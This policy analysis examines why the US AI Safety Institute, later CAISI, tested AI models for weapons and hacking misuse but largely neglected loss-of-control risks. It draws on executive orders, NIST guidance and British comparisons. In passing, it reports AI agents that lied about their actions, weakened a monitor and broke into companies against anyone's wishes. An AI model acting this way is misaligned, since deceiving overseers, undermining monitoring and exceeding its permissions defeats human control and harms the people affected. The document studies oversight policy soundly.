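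The agent that lied about its actions comes close to the order's third danger, evasion of oversight by deception. The other case fits the clause less well, since weakening a monitor need not involve hiding anything. Neither case was a catastrophe of the kind Somani and colleagues had in mind. If over-persistence explains this behavior, testing only whether an agent can get past a monitor would miss the problem. Evaluators would also have to give the agent ordinary work and see what it does when the monitor gets in the way of that work.

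Earlier work by the institute probably would not have prevented these incidents. OpenAI had its own safety staff, any guidance would have been voluntary, and a short test before release can miss behaviour that appears only in long use. The 19 cases come from a single company that chose to publish them, so they cannot show how often agents misbehave or whether OpenAI's are worse than its rivals'.

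The gap probably left the government less prepared. With a common test from 2024, officials could have compared the agents of 2026 with earlier ones, and guidance could have given companies a shared way to classify and report such cases. The incidents also show when the argument that models were too weak to worry about stopped holding. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and the main run of cases began about 17 months later. An institute that needed 20 months to build a test would have had to start in September 2024, a month before the memorandum, to have it ready by then.

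After one incident, OpenAI acknowledged that its security and internal monitoring had to improve as its models became more capable. *Control Failure*, a response to the incident by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called for much more public funding for research on control. It also objected to a proposal that would require audits of AI developers only twice a year and let the director of CAISI, the institute's successor, decide whether to hold more. The foundation wanted the law to require continuous monitoring of models still in development.

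## Judging the explanation: did the order and NIST's methods set the agenda?

The argument that the order and NIST's methods produced the focus on misuse has four steps:

1. The order's assignments to NIST named biology and cybersecurity but not loss of control.
2. NIST prefers subjects that it can measure and that interested parties can agree on.
3. In 2024, misuse was easier to measure than loss of control.
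4. So the institute worked on misuse first.

The premises are all roughly true, but several other pressures pushed the institute the same way, so the conclusion could be true for other reasons. The argument also has to account for both the institute's extensive work on weapons and hacking and its very limited work on loss of control, which may have different causes.

### How much the order explains

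Some of the best evidence for the order's influence concerns AI-generated content rather than weapons. In March 2024, soon after Kelly became director, she described three pillars of the institute's work: testing, safety and security protocols, and guidance on AI-generated content. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024), researchers would study watermarks that identify content as AI-made, and ways to trace where content came from and detect fakes. The order had asked the Commerce Department for a report on these techniques. NIST released its draft in April, three months before AI 800-1, so guidance on weapons and hacking was not the first to appear.

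Kelly told CSIS in July 2024 that the institute concentrated on the most advanced models partly because of its "origin story" in the order. That explains why it studied large general-purpose models and left lending software, for example, to existing regulators, but not why it tested those models for skill at biology rather than skill at deceiving people.

The order's vocabulary may also have had an effect. When Kelly's interviewer suggested that "dual-use" models are called that because people can use them for good or ill, she replied, "Exactly." That is the ordinary meaning of the phrase, but the order's definition also includes models that evade human control. An official who thinks of models as tools with good and bad users will naturally ask how to stop the bad users.

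However, Kelly had helped to create the order. She told CSIS that she was "one of the driving forces" behind it while working at the White House National Economic Council. If she and her colleagues already thought misuse was the most urgent danger, they could have written that view into the order and then acted on it at the institute. The order and the agenda would then match even if nobody at the institute consulted the order.

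The wording also doesn't explain why the institute treated two dangers so differently. Chemical weapons and the evasion of human control both appear in the order's definition, but neither appears by name in NIST's assignments. The institute took up chemical weapons anyway. Kelly mentioned them in July 2024 among the risks the institute was closely monitoring, and AI 800-1 covers them.

### Whether misuse was easier to measure

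Hacking was clearly easier to measure than loss of control, but it is harder to say the same of biology. Evaluators in both biology and loss of control had tests that were easy to run but only loosely related to the harm. They learned little from the institute's biology questions about a model's use in making weapons, or from the British shutdown test about what a model would do without instructions. NIST conceded in AI 800-1 that the science of measuring misuse was immature, but still wrote long guidance on it.

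Biology was further along because researchers had run experiments with people and several government departments knew a lot about weapons. But that makes expertise the explanation, rather than ease of measurement.

NIST doesn't seem to avoid hard subjects, since it has published on explainability and bias, neither of which has an agreed unit of measurement. In 2021 it published four principles for explainable AI, one of which is that a system's explanation should correctly reflect how it reached its output. A model that lied about its reasons would violate this principle, but nobody had a reliable way to check whether a large language model's explanations met it. In 2022 NIST published guidance on bias in AI, arguing that better data and software are not enough because bias also comes from people and institutions.

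NIST had no 270-day deadline for that work, though. A fairer premise is that NIST will study almost anything if it has time, but under pressure it starts where tests, experts and willing partners already exist. In early 2024, there were some rough tests for loss of control and a few experts on it, nearly all of them outside government.

### Companies, security agencies, parties and money

The companies' priorities can explain at most part of the institute's agenda. Kelly told CSIS that the labs were all focused on preventing cyberattacks and weapons development, and the institute depended on their cooperation. But the companies were also looking at dangers that the institute left alone. Their July 2023 commitments covered self-replication, and by the end of that year both OpenAI and Anthropic had safety policies that dealt with models acting autonomously. If the institute had simply followed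 the companies, it would have moved at least part of the way towards testing for loss of control.

The security agencies' expertise explains the record better. On this view, the institute would take up any danger that an experienced department could help with, whether or not the order had given NIST the job. That would explain its interest in chemical weapons. It also fits Kelly's description of protecting national security and public safety as "a pretty core government function" and of the institute as the "tip of the spear" in bringing the government's expertise to the companies. The explanation works less well for synthetic content, where the federal partner Kelly mentioned was the White House budget office, which does not specialise in fake videos.

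Political agreement may also explain the agenda. Few politicians of either party object to stopping terrorists from making nerve agents, but they disagree about bias and disinformation. A cautious official might therefore have favoured work on weapons and hacking to protect the institute after an election. If so, those subjects should survive a change of party better than more disputed ones, which can be checked against events after January 2025. It is harder to show that anyone chose the subjects for that reason in 2024.

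A lack of money could explain why the institute used public sets of hacking puzzles and biology questions, but not why it left out tests of autonomy. It could have borrowed those just as cheaply, since its British partner had already adapted some from METR.

A few subjects are especially useful for comparing these explanations, because they had some of the supposed causes and not others.

| Subject | Named in a task for NIST or Commerce | Covered by companies' July 2023 promises | Experienced federal partner | Published American work by January 2025 |
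|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tests and guidance |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tests of related skills, guidance |
| Chemical weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Guidance, request for information |
| Synthetic content | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Report |
| Self-replication | No | Yes | No | No tests or guidance |
| Deceiving supervisors | No | No | No | No tests or guidance |

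The companies' promises were not enough to get a subject onto the agenda, since they covered self-replication and the institute published nothing on it. Chemical weapons got attention even though the order named no task for them, probably because the institute could call on departments that knew about them. Synthetic content had no obvious security partner but still got attention, probably because the order asked for it. The two loss-of-control subjects had neither a task in the order nor a security partner.

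Six subjects are too few to prove much, and chemical weapons are a less independent case than they look. Some of the same experts and laboratories deal with both chemistry and biology, so an institute already working on one could add the other with little extra effort. Still, the pattern suggests that either an instruction or a capable partner could get work started, and that the order was only one of the ways a subject got onto the institute's agenda.

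### Britain without a standards agency

Britain's AI Safety Institute was part of a government science department, not a standards agency, and Biden's order did not apply to it. If the order and NIST's methods had been necessary for a focus on misuse, the British institute should have had different priorities.

The British institute evaluated most of the same subjects as the American one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) quotes its description of its evaluations, which covered "cyber, chemical, biological misuse; autonomous capabilities and the effectiveness of safeguards". The misuse subjects match the American ones, so neither the order nor a standards agency was needed to produce them. The main difference is autonomy, which the British institute tested but the American one did not in its published work.

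The British institute also studied safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, supported by several kinds of evidence rather than a single standard test. A developer might argue that its agent cannot reach the monitoring software, that a second system checks the agent's actions, and that the agent failed when evaluators ordered it to evade both. This approach suits loss of control better than NIST's reference materials do, and an agency used to benchmarks might have been slower to think of it.

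Comparing only the American and British institutes cannot establish whether NIST's methods kept autonomy off the American agenda, because the two institutes differed in other ways as well. The British institute had several times as much money and more staff, and it had grown out of a government effort to understand the risks of the most advanced AI.

The two institutes also worked together, so they were not independent cases. Speaking about the new international network of safety institutes, Kelly told CSIS that "we don't want to be duplicating functions". If Britain was already testing autonomy and sharing what it learned, her small staff had less reason to test it too. Avoiding duplication can only be part of the explanation, because both institutes ran hacking tests on the same models.

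In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the institute's mandate as having shifted twice in 15 months, from general AI safety to narrower national security concerns. The US government dropped "safety" from the American institute's name four months later. NIST's habits as a standards agency can't explain the British change. Both governments had also declined to sign the statement from the February AI summit in Paris, which suggests that they were responding to similar political pressures.

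### The institute after the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office with Executive Order 14148. If the text of Biden's order had kept biology and hacking on the institute's agenda, the institute should then have started to move away from them.

The order and NIST's methods did not set the agenda. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". He planned for its evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025).

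Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had told the institute to test for the same three risks that Lutnick listed, in the same sequence, and then for "system autonomy", which Lutnick left out. His staff may have worked from the memorandum and cut the last item, or these may simply have been the risks that people in Washington usually listed. Either way, a Republican administration that had recently revoked Biden's order kept three of the subjects his White House had assigned.

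The word "demonstrable" is also relevant to the premise about NIST's preferences. NIST had excluded "speculative risks" from its generative AI profile in 2024, but this may not have come from its habits as a measurement agency, since Lutnick, who came to government from Wall Street, drew much the same line. Politicians commonly prefer to focus on proven dangers because they have to defend what they spend.

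Some of the agenda did change. Lutnick also wanted the centre to look into foreign influence through "adversaries' AI systems", and on 30 September 2025, 119 days after his announcement, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in May 2026. In the letter his office released, Senator Budd praised this work for showing American businesses which Chinese models had security flaws. The centre could evidently take up a new subject quickly when its political superiors asked.

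Meanwhile, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk framework. Weapons and hacking stayed on the agenda while the administration tried to remove more disputed subjects, as the explanation based on political agreement predicts.

In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly attributed the survival of the institute's "core mission" to bipartisan support. Carson's group wanted the institute to survive, so he had a reason to stress continuity. However, the House Science Committee's unanimous vote on 25 June 2026 for a bill to put the centre into law is some further evidence for his claim.

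Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, so even its congressional supporters preferred "security" to "safety".

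#### More than 40 evaluations

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under Biden, the institute had published joint reports on just two models.

NIST announced the total on 5 May along with new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often gave the centre models with reduced safeguards or none. The new agreements also allowed tests in classified settings. The centre had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, so the terms were no longer exactly those the two companies had accepted under Biden.

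NIST did not break the total down by subject, and its announcement refers only to national security. People often describe the evaluations as tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, a list that comes from Lutnick's plan of the year before. That description is probably right for many of them. The total also does not show how many evaluations were full tests before release and how many were smaller studies of models already on the market.

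The centre's partnerships with other departments also grew. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, a 2024 announcement that the agency later updated, describes the TRAINS taskforce of government specialists as still expanding in May 2026. Biden's order did not create the taskforce, and the taskforce outlived it, which supports the view that expertise elsewhere in government helped keep the agenda unchanged.

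### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on the most advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It concentrates on hacking. It covers the defence of government networks, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers, the prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers, and tests of what new models can do in a cyberattack. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons, or the evasion of human control.

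| | Biden's order (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models concerned | Dual-use foundation models | Covered frontier models |
| Dangers that qualify a model | Examples include CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Threshold | Public, with an interim figure of 10^26 operations for reporting | Classified benchmarks |
| Who applies the threshold | Companies, under Commerce's rules | The director of the National Security Agency |
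| What companies do | Report to the government | May give the government up to 30 days' early access |
| NIST's part | Write guidelines and create benchmarks | Its director advises on the tests and the voluntary framework |

NIST's role had shrunk a great deal. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered frontier models. The order names several officials the NSA's director should consult on that decision, but not NIST's director.

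Outsiders can comment on a draft NIST standard, other laboratories can repeat the test, and NIST has to persuade industry to adopt it. None of this is true of a classified benchmark at a spy agency. If NIST's way of working had been the main source of the focus on misuse, handing the leading role to an agency with very different habits should have loosened that focus, but the government narrowed it to a single danger.

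By then, the models' capabilities probably had more influence. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes growing concern that Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic had at first limited Mythos to a small group of organisations, which used it to look for security flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is reason enough for a president to order hacking tests, even without a precedent from 2023.

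*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note by lawyers at Skadden, describes the new framework as continuing the voluntary commitments that Biden's White House obtained in 2023, with the emphasis now on cybersecurity and national security. The Congressional Research Service puts more weight on the difference and sees an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. Both descriptions can be correct. Biden's order as a whole covered far more than security, but the part that reached the institute's testing programme was already mostly about weapons and hacking, so the institute had to change less than the rest of the government.

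The evasion of human control did come up three days later in Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The government thus wanted control over the systems it would use itself, but it did not ask NIST to test whether the companies could control theirs.

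### The halt to publication and the August framework

In the week after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, who also said that some in the administration thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

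Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected within three weeks. In a letter his office released, he agreed that the NSA's expertise was vital but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the agency and publish what it could. He argued that outside researchers benefit from published findings.

Because of the halt, public evidence about what the centre tests mostly stops in June 2026. The centre may since have started testing for deception or dropped its biology work, and outsiders would have little way to find out. The case for continuity therefore rests on evidence from roughly the first seventeen months after the revocation.

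The order gave the administration until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said it met the deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, says the tests assess whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The government briefed companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that day that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, and that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish them. The framework was expected to resemble evaluations already under way, which would be another sign of continuity.

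AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks before the government's framework appeared. Those break-ins were failures of control, while the framework's tests measured hacking ability. The June order had set the subject before the break-ins became news, so the framework was not a considered response to them. The tests are still relevant, since an agent that cannot hack is less dangerous when it ignores its instructions, but they would not show which agents are likely to do so. The order's section on crime has a similar gap. It directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI agents to get data unlawfully, and an agent that breaks in when nobody wanted it to does not fit that description well.

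Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), criticised the arrangement because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. She proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. She also proposed that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get new models early, which is the kind of work NIST has always done.

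NIST was still building tests that summer, after losing its leading role in judging which models were dangerous. In July it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses data unavailable elsewhere to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

By November the centre's position was uncertain. The Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions. Some critics feared the administration would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

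The centre had no permanent head to argue either case. Its director was hired and dismissed within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's director was filling in. Trump's order of 29 September had also renamed it CAISSI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an era of super intelligence. If the report about the White House is accurate, NIST's methods will probably have even less influence on what the centre does next.

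### What the persistence can and cannot show

Biology and hacking stayed on the agenda after the order was gone, so the order was not needed to keep them there. That does not settle whether it put them there. Consider three explanations:

- The order started the focus on misuse and was still sustaining it in January 2025.
- The order started the focus, and then staff, contracts and habit sustained it.
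- The focus would have arisen without the order.

Suppose someone thinks these equally likely at the outset. If the order was sustaining the focus, revocation should probably have ended it, so give the focus a 20% chance of surviving anyway. Under either of the other explanations, give it a 90% chance. The numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. Once it is clear that the focus survived, the probability that the order was sustaining it falls from about 33% to

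0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 10%

The other two explanations rise to 45% each. They predict the agenda's survival equally well, so further years of the same agenda would not help to choose between them. Choosing requires evidence about how the work began.

Britain chose the same misuse subjects without the order or NIST, which suggests that the focus would have arisen anyway. So does the institute's early interest in chemical weapons, which no assignment to NIST named. The order is more likely to have shaped the form and timing of the work. It created the tasks that the institute was set up to do, and its deadline is the obvious reason the draft of AI 800-1 appeared on exactly the 270th day. Without the order, a government body would probably still have tested models for hacking and biological skills, though it might have started later and might not have been part of NIST.

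The order's influence on the neglect of loss of control was probably greater. After officials asked for work on synthetic content, NIST produced a draft within six months of the order, and the centre published an evaluation of foreign models within four months of Lutnick's request. A clear instruction in October 2023 to build tests for the evasion of human control would very likely have led to at least crude tests by the following summer. The memorandum's request for tests of autonomy is not a fair counterexample, because it came only 88 days before the change of president.

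NIST's methods are also partly to blame. Its staff chose to limit AI 800-1 to misuse, although the order's wording would have let them go further, and they left loss of control out of the generative AI profile. But NIST's caution as a measurement agency cannot explain later omissions that were not its decisions. Lutnick left autonomy off his list in 2025, and in June 2026 the White House wrote an order on dangerous models that provides only for tests of their hacking ability.
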